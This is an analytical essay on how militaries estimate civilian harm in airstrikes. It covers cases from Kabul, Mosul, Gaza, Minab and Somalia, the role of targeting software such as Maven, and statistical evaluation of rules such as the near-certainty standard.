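McHale found no breach of the law of war or the rules of engagement. Holder considers that finding part of the problem. To justify a strike, the crew had to report weapons, men of fighting age and movements that showed hostile intent. In Holder's reading of the cockpit transcript, the crew had already settled on a strike and set out to meet these requirements without asking whether the passengers were insurgents. He does not think the crew lied, and he acknowledges that one case cannot show how common this is.

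Both interpretations fit the transcript. A crew that simply believed it was watching the Taliban would have said many of the same things as a crew trying to qualify for permission to fire. In either case, requiring more certainty would not have been enough, because the people who had to provide it also chose which evidence to pass on.

### A vehicle that people had missed

The inquiries into the Kabul and Uruzgan strikes found that people misread video, dismissed warnings and failed to pass on what they knew. The public findings do not attribute either mistaken strike to targeting software.

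Software reportedly had a role in a 2019 strike in Barisha, Syria. US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State, and most of the surveillance was focused there. About 300 meters away, two friends were driving a farm laborer named Barakat home from a day's work at an olive press. Shabibi, drawing on Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, writes that Maven's software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The helicopter attack killed both friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo. Barakat lost his right arm and some of the use of his left hand.

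If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle on the road. But even a certain detection does not establish that the vehicle is a threat. The time and place were additional evidence, because a car moving at night near a raid on the Islamic State's leader was more likely to be hostile than one on an ordinary road. Still, it could have belonged to someone who lived in the village.

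A high confidence score can thus be accurate but measure something other than what the commander needs to know. In Kabul and Uruzgan, people had hours to correct a false belief. In Barisha, the software drew attention to a car during a raid, when a commander might have had little time to learn more about it. A detector that finds more vehicles also gives the commander more of these decisions to make.

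The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by NPR, the American public radio network, but never released the results. The public record therefore does not show what else the commander knew about the car.

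## Bystanders whom the harm estimate misses

The strike cell in Kabul counted two adults at a house where its missile killed ten people. Even a commander's strict limit on expected harm does not protect people whom the staff's forecast leaves out.

### From buildings to a number

Azmat Khan's December 2021 investigation in The New York Times, reprinted in the Pulitzer Prizes' *Finalist*, describes how American forces estimated collateral damage in their air war against the Islamic State (ISIS) in Iraq and Syria. Analysts asked whether civilians might use a building as well as the enemy. They then studied the civilians' pattern of life and calculated how many a strike would probably kill or wound. If the military had time to plan, a computer combined the pattern of life with the population density, the weapon and the type of structure, such as a concrete building or a mud hut. The officer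 who approved the strike also considered other dangers, such as explosives stored nearby.

The simplest such calculation multiplies the number of people in each building by each person's chance of being harmed by the weapon, then adds up the results. Suppose six bystanders live in the targeted house, where each has an 80 percent chance of being harmed, and five people live next door, where the chance is 10 percent. The estimate is 4.8 + 0.5 = 5.3. If the army's records list only one of the six, the estimate falls to 0.8 + 0.5 = 1.3, about a quarter of the correct figure, even if the specialists know the weapon's effects perfectly.

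Most strikes in that war got a much quicker check. Strike cells found and attacked the vast majority of targets within minutes or hours, and in urgent cases they often judged the risk to civilians from live video. Some of the "collateral scans" analysts relied on were as short as 11 seconds.

### Why unseen people count as absent

An army looks for positive evidence that its target is present, but it often treats a lack of evidence of bystanders as a sign that there are none. Its cameras also follow the target. In February 2017, American forces struck a "high value individual" at a funeral in Mosul and injured two civilians. Two aircraft had zoomed in on the man because he was so important, and neither was watching the wider scene. In more than half of the cases where the US military acknowledged harming civilians, someone had entered the target area after the weapon was fired. Khan notes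 that a wider field of view or another drone might have prevented many of these deaths, but the military was short of drones.

People indoors are even harder to count. In January 2017, a crew struck a building in East Mosul that it believed held four ISIS fighters. The first bomb only partly collapsed the building, so the crew bombed it again. A later review of the images found that four adults and four children had been moving in the ruins before the second strike, but the drone's angle had obscured them. The military accepted that eight civilians had died.

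Analysts can also miss people who stay indoors. Some of the military's documents cited a belief that people leave their homes when they hear aircraft. An analyst who believed this would see no one outside and assume the houses were empty. According to residents, neighbors instead huddled together in one house or a few, where the drones could not see them.

### Two hostages in a compound

Officials can miss bystanders even when they watch for much longer than a brief scan. The January 2015 strike that killed the hostages Warren Weinstein and Giovanni Lo Porto followed hundreds of hours of surveillance, President Obama said that April. Officials had inferred from their intelligence that the compound was al-Qaeda's and held no civilians, but the CIA did not know exactly who was inside, Childress and Boghani reported. The White House said officials also had no information that Ahmed Farouq, an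 American al-Qaeda leader who died in the strike, was there.

Captors have reason to keep hostages out of sight, so more video of the same kind may not help. Suppose analysts begin with a 30 percent chance that a family lives in a compound, a 5 percent chance that it holds a captive and a 65 percent chance of neither. A family member would appear in the yard on half of all days, and a captive never would. After ten days without a sighting, the chance of a family has fallen to 0.04 percent, but the chance of a captive has risen from 5 to 7 percent. The empty yard nearly rules out a family, but it is equally consistent with a captive and with neither. Analysts who concluded from it that no bystander was present would be wrong in about one in 14 such cases.

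Jameel Jaffer of the American Civil Liberties Union said this and other strikes showed "a significant gap" between the government's stated standards and those it actually used. He may be right, but officials could also have sincerely applied the near-certainty standard and still killed the hostages, because people can be nearly certain and still be wrong.

### What the Pentagon's own records show

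The US military keeps assessments of reports that its strikes harmed civilians. The New York Times used information requests and lawsuits to obtain 1,311 of at least 2,866 such assessments for Iraq and Syria, covering September 2014 to January 2018. The military had judged 216 of the reports credible, meaning the strike more likely than not caused civilian casualties. Journalists visited the sites of 60 credible cases, and in 35 they found the exact place of the attack and people who had survived or witnessed it.

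The table compares how often two causes appeared in the military's records and at the sites the Times visited. One strike can have several causes, so the shares overlap.

| Cause | Share of cases in the Pentagon's records | Share of cases at visited sites | Share of deaths and injuries at visited sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failure to detect civilians | About 20% | 37% | Nearly 75% |
| Misidentification of civilians as fighters | 4% | 17% | Nearly 33% |

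The visited sites were not a random sample. Large attacks may be easier to trace, which would raise the shares in the last column. But the military's percentages are probably too low, because it investigated so little on the ground. In the 1,311 assessments, investigators visited one strike site and interviewed witnesses or survivors in two cases. Lawrence Lewis, a former Pentagon and State Department adviser who worked on a 2018 study of civilian deaths, wrote with a colleague that a military with few troops on the ground should expect to undercount misidentifications.

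The military often checked its forecasts with the same kind of video it used to make them. In January 2017, it struck a house in the Zerai neighborhood of Mosul, expecting no civilian casualties. The 82 seconds of footage after the strike showed no dead or injured civilians, so the military dismissed a report that civilians had died. More than three years later, it acknowledged that sixteen had been killed. Until then, the forecast of zero would have appeared correct in its records.

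The gap was larger in Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria. In July 2016, a special operations task force bombed three "staging areas" there and reported killing 85 fighters. After an investigation, it concluded that between seven and 24 civilians "intermixed with the fighters" might have died. Khan investigated on the ground and found that more than 120 villagers had died. Survivors said some 200 people had walked to four houses at the edge of the hamlet every night for a month to get away from the fighting. Drones had been overhead for weeks, and the villagers assumed the crews knew who they were. Residents also said ISIS had not been near any of the houses, so the task force may have mistaken some civilians for fighters and missed many others who were indoors.

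Captain Bill Urban, a spokesman for US Central Command, said that ISIS fighters based themselves among civilians and often used them as human shields. He said that crews facing credible threats often lacked time, and that investigators might be unable to reach sites in hostile territory. At the visited sites, misidentification was just as common in strikes planned far in advance, so lack of time cannot fully explain it.

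### Counting people in Gaza by neighborhood

The Israeli military reportedly estimated how many people were in a house from data about the surrounding area. It tracked more than a million phones to see how many residents had left each of Gaza's 620 blocks, according to press reports summarized by Human Rights Watch. Officers told journalists that the military used the resulting map in deciding what it could do in a place and which weapons to use. Two people cited by the NZ Herald said software also used image recognition on drone footage to count civilians.

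A December 2024 New York Times investigation, which drew on interviews with more than 100 soldiers and officials, found that the military used a "crude statistical model" to assess the risk to civilians, according to a summary by the news site Nukta. *Israel is falsely designating Gaza areas as empty*, a 2025 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, describes the calculation. The army labeled a neighborhood "green" if it estimated that no more than 20 percent of the residents remained. It then reduced the number of residents in every house by the neighborhood's evacuation rate. If ten people had lived in a house before the war and 80 percent of the neighborhood's residents had supposedly left, the system showed two.

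Phones are a poor way to count people in a place without electricity. Human Rights Watch pointed out that Israel had cut the power lines and that the war had badly damaged the phone network. Suppose 80 of every 100 phones in an area go offline, but half of those belong to people who stayed and could not charge them. The army would estimate that 20 percent of residents remained when 60 percent had.

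Even an accurate average for the neighborhood can be wrong for a particular house, because families tend to leave together. If every household has ten people and 80 percent of households leave, the average is two people per house, but four in five houses are empty and the rest hold ten people each. For a large number of houses chosen at random, the errors would cancel out and the predicted total would be right.

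An army looking for a particular man does not choose houses at random. If it strikes when he is at home, his presence is itself evidence about his family. Suppose he has nine relatives, and that their household had a 20 percent chance of staying. If they stayed, there is a 90 percent chance that the army will find him at home, and if they left, a 10 percent chance. Once the army has found him there, the probability that the family stayed is:

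(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.69

The expected number of relatives in the house is therefore about 6.2, but the neighborhood formula gives 1.8. The fact that makes him detectable also makes the formula less reliable. A formula that only subtracts from the pre-war number would also miss anyone who has moved in since, such as Tomas's sister and her children.

Fortune (2024) reported that sources told +972 Magazine some systems often misjudged how many other people were in a building. The AI Incident Database, which reproduces much of the magazine's Lavender investigation, quotes B., the senior officer, as saying that in the first week of the war "you didn't really count people" in each house because "you couldn't really tell if they're at home or not." +972 Magazine also reported that the bombing of one school in 2025 killed three times as many civilians as the army had estimated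 were in the building.

In May 2025, an airstrike in Khan Younis hit the home of a doctor, Alaa al-Najjar, and killed nine of her ten children. Her husband died of his wounds days later. The army said it had targeted "suspects" and that Khan Younis had been evacuated. One intelligence source who worked in an area of the city said it was marked green when it "clearly wasn't". No public evidence shows what estimate the army had for the al-Najjar house, or whether it used the formula there.

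The IDF says its assessments of collateral damage comply with the law of armed conflict. The Forward reported that the IDF, responding to the Times, acknowledged changing its rules of engagement but said it had consistently used lawful means and methods. +972 Magazine asked for comment on its 2025 findings but had no response to print at publication. Multiple sources told the magazine that the mass killing resulted from lenient policies on civilian deaths, not from a mistake. That would limit what better estimates could achieve, since an accurate count of ten bystanders does not stop a strike if the limit is 20.

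### A school in an old target file

An estimate can also fail because the army misidentifies a building. On February 28, 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, a Tomahawk cruise missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials who said at least 168 people died, more than 100 of them children under 12. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children.

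The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images found that it was inside the base's perimeter until a wall went up between 2013 and 2016. A Washington Post analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) found that the school had separate entrances by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. Anyone using a file from before the wall would have had no reason to include schoolchildren in the estimate.

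In March, people briefed on a preliminary US military inquiry said that Central Command had taken its target coordinates from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency data, according to WRTV's *Outdated intelligence blamed for US missile strike that killed 165*. Human Rights Watch argued in *Iran* (2026) that using such old data showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

In September, Ведомости's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Russian news item, relayed Bloomberg's reporting that the Pentagon's internal inquiry blamed old intelligence, late updates to satellite images and too much trust in AI. A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), adds that an American analyst had noticed the changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database. The military therefore had the correct information, but in a place where the people planning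 the strike would not find it.

According to the same report, US officials said some staff at Central Command relied too heavily on the Maven Smart System, the targeting platform that grew out of Project Maven, and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir, which makes the platform, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in it. If the officials are right, the staff skipped a check because they thought the software was doing it.

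Other accounts put more of the blame on people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* attributes that conclusion to its sources, and explains that reviewers with only old images would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, for the sake of "expediency". The sources said that these warnings were in the Pentagon's target-development platform. This is hard to reconcile with the account that staff were waiting for software to warn them, unless the two accounts concern different systems or people.

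No inquiry has publicly established that AI played any part in the strike. The reported claims are that people trusted a platform to catch old data. No public account shows that software picked the school on its own or mistook children for soldiers. The Pentagon assigned the investigation to a general outside Central Command. According to lawmakers cited by KEYT, the general submitted a first version in April, and Central Command then held on to it. *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago* (2026), an Associated Press reconstruction carried by 95.5 WSB, quotes President Trump as saying in June, "I don't think it was us." O'Connor reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November.

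Speed may have mattered regardless of what the software did. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. If checking each site against a current image took half an hour, checking 1,000 would take 500 hours of work. Lewis told O'Connor that civilian deaths in earlier wars "often came from false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI that merely copies existing military tasks can speed up this kind of error.

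### How optimization magnifies the errors

These errors do more damage when software chooses among many contexts than when they concern a single house or site, as the earlier four-context table shows. Suppose the army adds a limit of 1.0 expected bystander harmed, and the software picks the most detectable context within that limit. With correct figures, the home (5.0) and the workplace (2.0) exceed the limit, so the software picks the vehicle (0.5).

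Now suppose staff estimate the harm at the home as 0.8, which could happen if they saw only 16 percent of the people there and counted no one else. The home then falls within the limit and ranks first because its detectability is 0.90. The army has followed its rule, but the true harm is still 5.0, ten times that of the vehicle.

Overestimating the harm does far less damage. If staff overestimated the harm for the vehicle at 1.5, the software would move on to the isolated site, where the man is harder to find but the expected harm is only 0.1. Underestimating the harm at the isolated site would change nothing, because the vehicle would still rank above it. Errors increase harm only when they make a crowded, highly detectable context look safe.

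Such errors need not be common. Suppose staff have a 10 percent chance of wrongly passing the home and, independently, a 10 percent chance of wrongly passing the workplace. The software then picks the home 10 percent of the time, the workplace 9 percent and the vehicle 81 percent. The expected harm is:

0.10 × 5.0 + 0.09 × 2.0 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 1.085

This is above the limit of 1.0, although the estimated harm of every choice was within it. Wrongly passed contexts make up 19 percent of the choices and cause 63 percent of the harm. If the software picked at random among the contexts that passed, the same errors would produce an expected harm of about 0.5. A longer list of contexts makes the problem worse. With ten crowded contexts, all more detectable than the vehicle, the chance that staff wrongly pass at least one is 65 percent.

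James Smith and Robert Winkler described a related effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006). Even if every estimate is correct on average, the estimate for the option that looks best tends to be too favorable. If an army picks the context with the lowest harm estimate, that estimate is no higher than the one for the context that is truly safest. The estimate for the safest context is right on average, and the true harm of the chosen context can't be lower than that of the safest one. So, on average, the estimate for the chosen context is no higher than its true harm, and it is lower if errors ever lead the army to pick a more harmful context.

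For example, suppose ten contexts would each harm 2.0 bystanders, and the estimates contain independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1.0. The lowest of the ten estimates will average 0.46, because the lowest of ten standard normal draws averages -1.54. The army would usually find a context with an estimate below a limit of 1.0, even though all ten would harm 2.0 bystanders.

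In this example, the army would do no better by choosing at random, since all the contexts are equally dangerous. Smith and Winkler's result concerns how much worse the outcome is than the estimate, and choosing the context with the lowest estimated harm may still be the best available policy. The army in the four-context example does worse than that because it uses the estimates only to screen contexts and then ranks the remaining ones by detectability. It can therefore pass over a safer context for one whose estimate is badly wrong.

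Something similar happened before the June 2015 strike on a car-bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq. American specialists planned the strike and the Dutch air force carried it out. The Netherlands allowed only strikes with an expected civilian toll of zero. According to the military investigation that the Times obtained, the specialists "worked and reworked" the target, calculating which munitions to use, until their model gave zero. The strike set off the explosives in the factory, and a visible shock wave spread more than 750 feet. As many as 70 civilians died, most of them from displaced families squatting in abandoned houses nearby.

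The optimizer's curse explains only part of this. In Smith and Winkler's model, the errors are random, so some estimates are too high and others too low. At Hawija, however, the harm model badly underestimated the secondary explosion, and the nearest civilian concern on record was a shed. The specialists could lower the estimated harm by changing the bomb, but trying more versions would not have shown them that the estimate left out families who lived there.

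Smith and Winkler recommend combining each estimate with what the decision-maker knew beforehand. Suppose an army knows that strikes on similar homes harm four bystanders on average, and its estimate for a particular home is about as uncertain as that average. It should then weight the two numbers equally, so an estimate of 0.8 becomes 2.4 and the home no longer falls under a limit of 1.0. But the army can only know the average if it counts the dead after earlier strikes. The two intelligence sources who described the Gaza formula to +972 Magazine said that the Israeli army made no such counts.

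## Rules that limit civilian harm, and their measured effects

Commanders must act on estimates of civilian harm that may be badly wrong, so the rules they apply to those estimates matter. A rule may set a maximum number of civilian deaths, require a comparison between possible attacks, or specify who must prove that a house is empty. Some rules took effect or lapsed at a known time, which lets researchers compare civilian deaths before and after.

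### Proportionality and the duty to compare

The law of armed conflict prohibits an attack if the expected harm to civilians and their property would be excessive in relation to the "concrete and direct military advantage" that the attacker anticipates. This proportionality rule appears in Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The rule sets no numerical limit, so five expected deaths might be lawful in an attack on a senior commander but unlawful in an attack on a lookout.

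In the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Use of AI-DSS and Facial Recognition Technology*, Emelie Andersin of Leiden University describes proportionality as a qualitative human judgment that statistics can distort. A commander may rely too much on a recommendation if software gives it a misleadingly high confidence score. A harm estimate of 0.8 could also mislead, because it looks precise even if staff based it on an old census.

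Under proportionality, a commander can judge each attack on its own, but Article 57 of the same protocol adds two duties that require comparing alternatives. When an attacker can choose between several military objectives that offer a similar military advantage, it must choose the attack it expects to endanger civilians least. It must also take all feasible precautions in choosing its means and methods to avoid, or at least minimize, civilian harm. This second duty may fit better when an army is deciding whether to strike a man at home or on the road, since the objective is the same man.

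A numerical cap doesn't require that comparison. In the four-context example, a commander with a cap of three could approve the workplace without considering the vehicle. Under the duty to compare, the commander would have to consider both and, if the vehicle's 0.50 chance of success counts as similar to the workplace's 0.60, choose the vehicle, which puts a quarter as many bystanders at risk.

Lowering the cap to 1.0 would produce the same choice in this case, but it would also bar every attack on a man whose safest context has an expected harm of 1.5 bystanders, however dangerous he is. And if another man had two equally detectable contexts, with expected harms of 0.9 and 0.1, the cap would allow either.

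The duty to compare has weaknesses. The protocol does not define "similar", and an army that fears a man will escape can argue that a 0.50 chance of success is not similar to a 0.60 chance. The duty also covers only the options officers know about, so it does little if their software alerts them only to houses. Neither the United States nor Israel has joined the protocol. The International Committee of the Red Cross considers the duty to choose the least dangerous objective binding on all states as customary law, but the United States has disputed this. The IDF says it follows the rules of proportionality and precautions in attack.

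To measure what Article 57 has changed, researchers would need to know which options commanders considered and rejected, and armies do not publish this. Rules that a particular command adopted on a particular date are easier to study.

### Presuming that a house is occupied

In August 2008, an American air strike killed dozens of civilians in the Afghan village of Azizabad. General David McKiernan, who commanded the NATO-led force, responded in September with a directive that tightened the rules on using force where civilians might be present. His successors restricted force further. General Stanley McChrystal's directive of July 2009 allowed troops to bomb or shell homes only under limited conditions. General John Allen's directive of November 2011 required them to presume that every compound was civilian until it was apparent that it was not.

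If troops must presume that civilians live in a compound, someone has to show that the family has left before troops may strike. Without that presumption, troops may strike any compound where they have seen no civilians, so video of an empty yard is enough.

Suppose families live in 80 of 100 compounds, and a short look at the video shows someone in half of those 80. A crew that treats unseen people as absent will regard 60 compounds as empty, although 40 of them hold families. If the crew instead applies the presumption, it will treat all 60 as occupied until it has better evidence. It will spare the 40 families but have to delay or give up attacks on the 20 compounds that are empty.

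Protecting civilians may shift some of the risk to troops. McChrystal also introduced an award for "courageous restraint". According to research cited in *Double Standards* (Raman, Lushenko and Kreps, 2021), the initiative saved more civilians but soon failed because more American troops became casualties.

The UN mission in Afghanistan attributed 552 civilian deaths to air strikes by international forces in 2008, 359 in 2009 and 171 in 2010. The toll fell while the number of foreign troops rose steeply, which suggests the directives had an effect. But the commanders were changing their whole strategy at the same time, and by the UN's count about 90 of the 2008 deaths happened at Azizabad alone. Allen's explicit presumption came after these years, so the figures don't measure its effect.

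### The near-certainty standard in Pakistan

In May 2013, President Obama announced the near-certainty standard for drone strikes outside declared war zones. The target had to pose a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, capture had to be infeasible, and officials had to be nearly certain that they had identified the target correctly and that the strike would cause no civilian casualties. Until then, according to Raman and colleagues, officials had needed only "reasonable certainty", which tolerated some civilian deaths.

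To estimate the effect, Raman and colleagues used the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's data on strikes in Pakistan. They took the midpoint between the lowest and highest reported tolls for each strike, then added up the deaths by month. Officials who had carried out the policy told them it took effect long before Obama's speech, so the researchers set its start at July 2011.

Their method is a regression discontinuity design. Researchers fit one trend line to the months before a cutoff date and another to the months after, and treat the gap between the lines at the cutoff as the effect of the policy. The reasoning is that most other influences, such as better cameras, change gradually, so they would make the trend steeper or flatter but not make it jump.

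In months with strikes, civilian deaths fell from an average of 11.9 a month before the cutoff to 1.7 after it. Average monthly strike precision, the share of those killed who were combatants, rose from 69 to 95 percent. Pooling all the deaths gives a smaller rise, from 73 to 91 percent. The next table divides the study's totals into three periods.

| Period | Strikes | Civilian deaths | Civilian deaths per strike |
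|---|---|---|---|
| Before July 2011 | 263 | 607 | 2.3 |
| July 2011 to May 2013 | 106 | 83 | 0.8 |
| After May 2013 | 61 | 7 | 0.1 |

The study's text mentions 351 strikes, but these figures add up to 430, so small differences deserve little weight.

Raman and colleagues estimated the gap at the cutoff twice, once with a window of 16 to 22 months on each side and once with a window of four years.

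| Outcome | Effect, shorter window | Robust p-value | Effect, four-year window | Robust p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civilian deaths per month | −12.6 | 0.069 | −8.5 | 0.144 |
| Strike precision | +20 points | 0.088 | +12 points | 0.147 |
| Civilian deaths per strike, by month | −2.2 | 0.100 | −1.1 | 0.230 |

A p-value is the probability of finding a gap at least this large if the policy had no effect. Researchers commonly look for a value below 0.05, and none of these is that low. Some of the study's other calculations give values below 0.05, but they allow less for errors in the fitted trend. The evidence for a sudden drop is suggestive, and it weakens when the window includes more data.

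### How much of the fall came from the standard

The cutoff came almost two years before the announcement. The officials' accounts support that date, but Raman and colleagues also confirmed it by searching the data for the point where the trend broke. If researchers choose a date partly because deaths fell then, they will tend to find a larger and more significant drop than if they had chosen it without seeing the data. Raman and colleagues also moved the cutoff through every month from October 2010 to May 2013 and found the strongest results around July 2011. This supports the timing of the fall but does not identify its cause.

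A single strike may also strongly influence the result. The strike on the jirga at Datta Khel in March 2011, four months before the cutoff, killed 38 civilians and tribal police by the villagers' account. The study gives the most weight to months near the cutoff. In a straight-line fit of this kind with a 22-month window, 38 extra deaths in that month raise the estimated gap by about six deaths a month, roughly half the reported effect. If officials tightened the rules because the spring had been so deadly, the following months would probably have been less deadly even without a new rule.

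Raman and colleagues found no significant sudden change in civilian deaths per strike or in the number of strikes per month. They take the steady number of strikes as a sign that each strike became safer. But a month's toll is the number of strikes multiplied by the average deaths per strike, so if the toll suddenly fell, at least one of these must have fallen too. The most likely explanation is that the data are too noisy to show the drop, because one strike can kill dozens of civilians and the next none.

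Averages over each full period are less noisy. Strikes fell from 5.2 to 3.2 a month, and civilian deaths per strike fell from 2.3 to 0.5. The drop in strikes alone would have cut monthly civilian deaths from 11.9 to 7.3, while the drop in deaths per strike alone would have cut them to 2.8. Most of the decline therefore came from fewer civilian deaths per strike, though fewer strikes also helped. Deaths of other people fell only from 6.3 to 5.5 per strike.

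A working near-certainty standard should produce that pattern. But civilians in Pakistan were also leaving houses where militants stayed, and the United States had reduced the explosive power of its missiles. Those changes would produce much the same pattern. Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the targets may have changed their behavior. They wanted to compare Pakistan with Afghanistan, where the rules were looser over the same years, but did not have the data. The civilian toll per strike also fell by about two-thirds after July 2011 and then by another 85 percent after May 2013. Officials may have applied the standard more strictly over time, or other causes may have continued to lower the toll.

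The study's estimate that the standard averted 320 deaths depends on the strong assumption that the toll per strike would otherwise have stayed the same. Raman and colleagues randomly assigned tolls from the Obama administration's strikes before the cutoff to the later strikes, repeated this 5,000 times, and compared the average with the actual toll.

Simple arithmetic gives a similar figure. At 2.3 civilian deaths each, the 167 later strikes would have killed about 385 civilians instead of 90, a difference of 295. If smaller missiles and changes in residents' behavior would have halved the toll anyway, the standard would account for about 103 fewer deaths. The standard probably saved lives, but the data are insufficient to determine whether it saved dozens or hundreds.

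### Limits on expected deaths

A non-combatant cutoff value is the number of expected civilian deaths above which a strike needs higher approval or is barred. Requiring approval may stop far fewer strikes than a ban would. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defense secretary's approval for any air strike they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. That July, The New York Times reported that they had proposed more than 50 such strikes and that he had approved them all.

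In the American approval process that Raman and colleagues describe, a lawyer checks a proposed strike against a cutoff value, which varies with the certainty standard. The near-certainty standard resembles a cutoff of zero, but it also sets how sure officials must be. An 11-second scan that shows nobody near a house might produce an estimate of zero, but it should not make anyone nearly certain that the house is empty.

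In Gaza, the limit on civilian deaths for each junior fighter was reportedly 15 to 20, then five, then higher again. B., the senior officer, complained that a limit of five made attacks difficult, which suggests that the limit changed decisions.

A hypothetical example shows how much the level of the limit can matter. Suppose 100 junior fighters are at home in separate houses, and a strike would kill everyone in the house. Twenty of the houses hold two bystanders each, 50 hold six and 30 hold twelve. If the limit is 15 bystanders per strike, officers may carry out all 100 strikes and kill 700 bystanders, but if it is five, they may carry out only 20 strikes and kill 40.

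The limit also applies to each strike separately, so if officers find twice as many targets, twice as many bystanders can die without any strike exceeding it. A cap of five may be a hard constraint for the officer planning a strike, but commanders can change it. If they raise it whenever it prevents too many attacks, then over the course of the war they are accepting more civilian deaths in order to carry out more strikes, as they would under a penalty.

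The IDF replies that it assesses each strike individually rather than "categorically", and that commanders judge proportionality by what they know before a strike, not by its results.

The IDF and the officers could both be describing real procedures, because an army can set a ceiling on expected civilian deaths in strikes on junior fighters and still estimate the harm separately for each house. Whether commanders judged proportionality depends on how they treated strikes below the ceiling. If staff expected eight deaths and the ceiling was 15, a commander might have weighed those deaths against the value of killing one junior fighter, which would be a proportionality judgment, or might have approved the strike just because eight is less than 15, which would not. Records of strikes that commanders rejected despite an estimate below the ceiling would help show which practice was usual, but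 the IDF has not published any.

### Somalia, where the rules and the software changed together

In March 2017, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". This loosened rules that had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. His administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. That December, according to Katrina Manson, the military introduced Project Maven's object-detection software at Baledogle, an air base in Somalia where US special forces were stationed.

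*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) compares Airwars' records for the two years before and the two years after the software arrived. The deaths per strike below are calculated from the figures summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
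| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly harmed civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier average of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the higher toll per strike accounts for the other 19.

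The higher toll per strike may also be partly chance. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. Those shares differ by about six percentage points, with a standard error of about five, so the gap could easily have arisen without any change in how dangerous a strike was.

The Intercept (2025) reports that attacks in Somalia tripled after Trump relaxed the targeting rules in his first term. The Maven software arrived during the same years, so either change could explain the increase. Looser rules let commanders approve attacks that they would previously have had to reject. Maven was meant to find more targets and speed up the work, so it could have led to more deaths even if each strike was as accurate as before.

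The two changes were nine months apart, so the two years "before Maven" include nine months under the looser rules, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. Researchers could learn more by dividing the strikes into three periods, with breaks in March and December 2017. If strikes rose sharply between those months, Maven cannot have caused that part of the increase. Even a jump after December would not prove that Maven was the cause, since commanders may have taken months to make full use of their new authority. Shabibi also names a growing use of private contractors as a possible factor.

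The software's reported inaccuracy makes it a less likely cause of the additional strikes. Manson reports that the first generation of Maven's models had a detection accuracy below 30 percent in unfamiliar terrain and uncertain conditions, and at times below 10 percent. Models that inaccurate would not have supplied many useful targets. But those figures may not apply to Somalia, because the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of drone footage from there. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American wars.

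The best evidence would be a list of the strikes that used AI, but the military may not have one. Airwars asked US Central Command about the strike that killed a man named Abdul-Rahman. A spokesperson first said there was "no indication that AI was used", then said the command had no way of knowing whether the strike was one of 85 that an official had described as using AI. If commands do not record which strikes used AI, researchers cannot compare those strikes with others.

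Shabibi found no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's "superior technology" is critical to protecting civilians in war. The Somali figures do not support that claim, but they also do not show that Maven caused the deaths. The change in rules is at least as good an explanation.

### American policy in late 2026

Trump's second administration has loosened the rules again. It has allowed lower-ranking officials to authorize lethal force and broadened the categories of targets, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). It has also lifted restrictions on drone strikes and raids outside declared combat zones, according to *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (DeCamp, 2026). American forces carried out a record 124 air strikes in Somalia in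 2025. By December 1, 2026, they had carried out at least 104 more (DeCamp, 2026, *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year*).

The Pentagon has cut most of the staff whose job was to reduce civilian harm. Under its 2022 Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan, it had placed specialists in regional commands to study civilian life around possible targets and set up a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence to train staff and assess harm.

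In early 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth asked top commanders whether to cut 65 percent of the civilian protection program's staff, keep a small office in Washington, or end the program. Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* that nine commanders chose the 65 percent cut, which preserved the most, and two rejected all three options. Central Command asked to keep all 16 of its specialists. According to a memo, cutting them would increase "risk of target misidentification", so commanders saw the program partly as a way to avoid wasting strikes.

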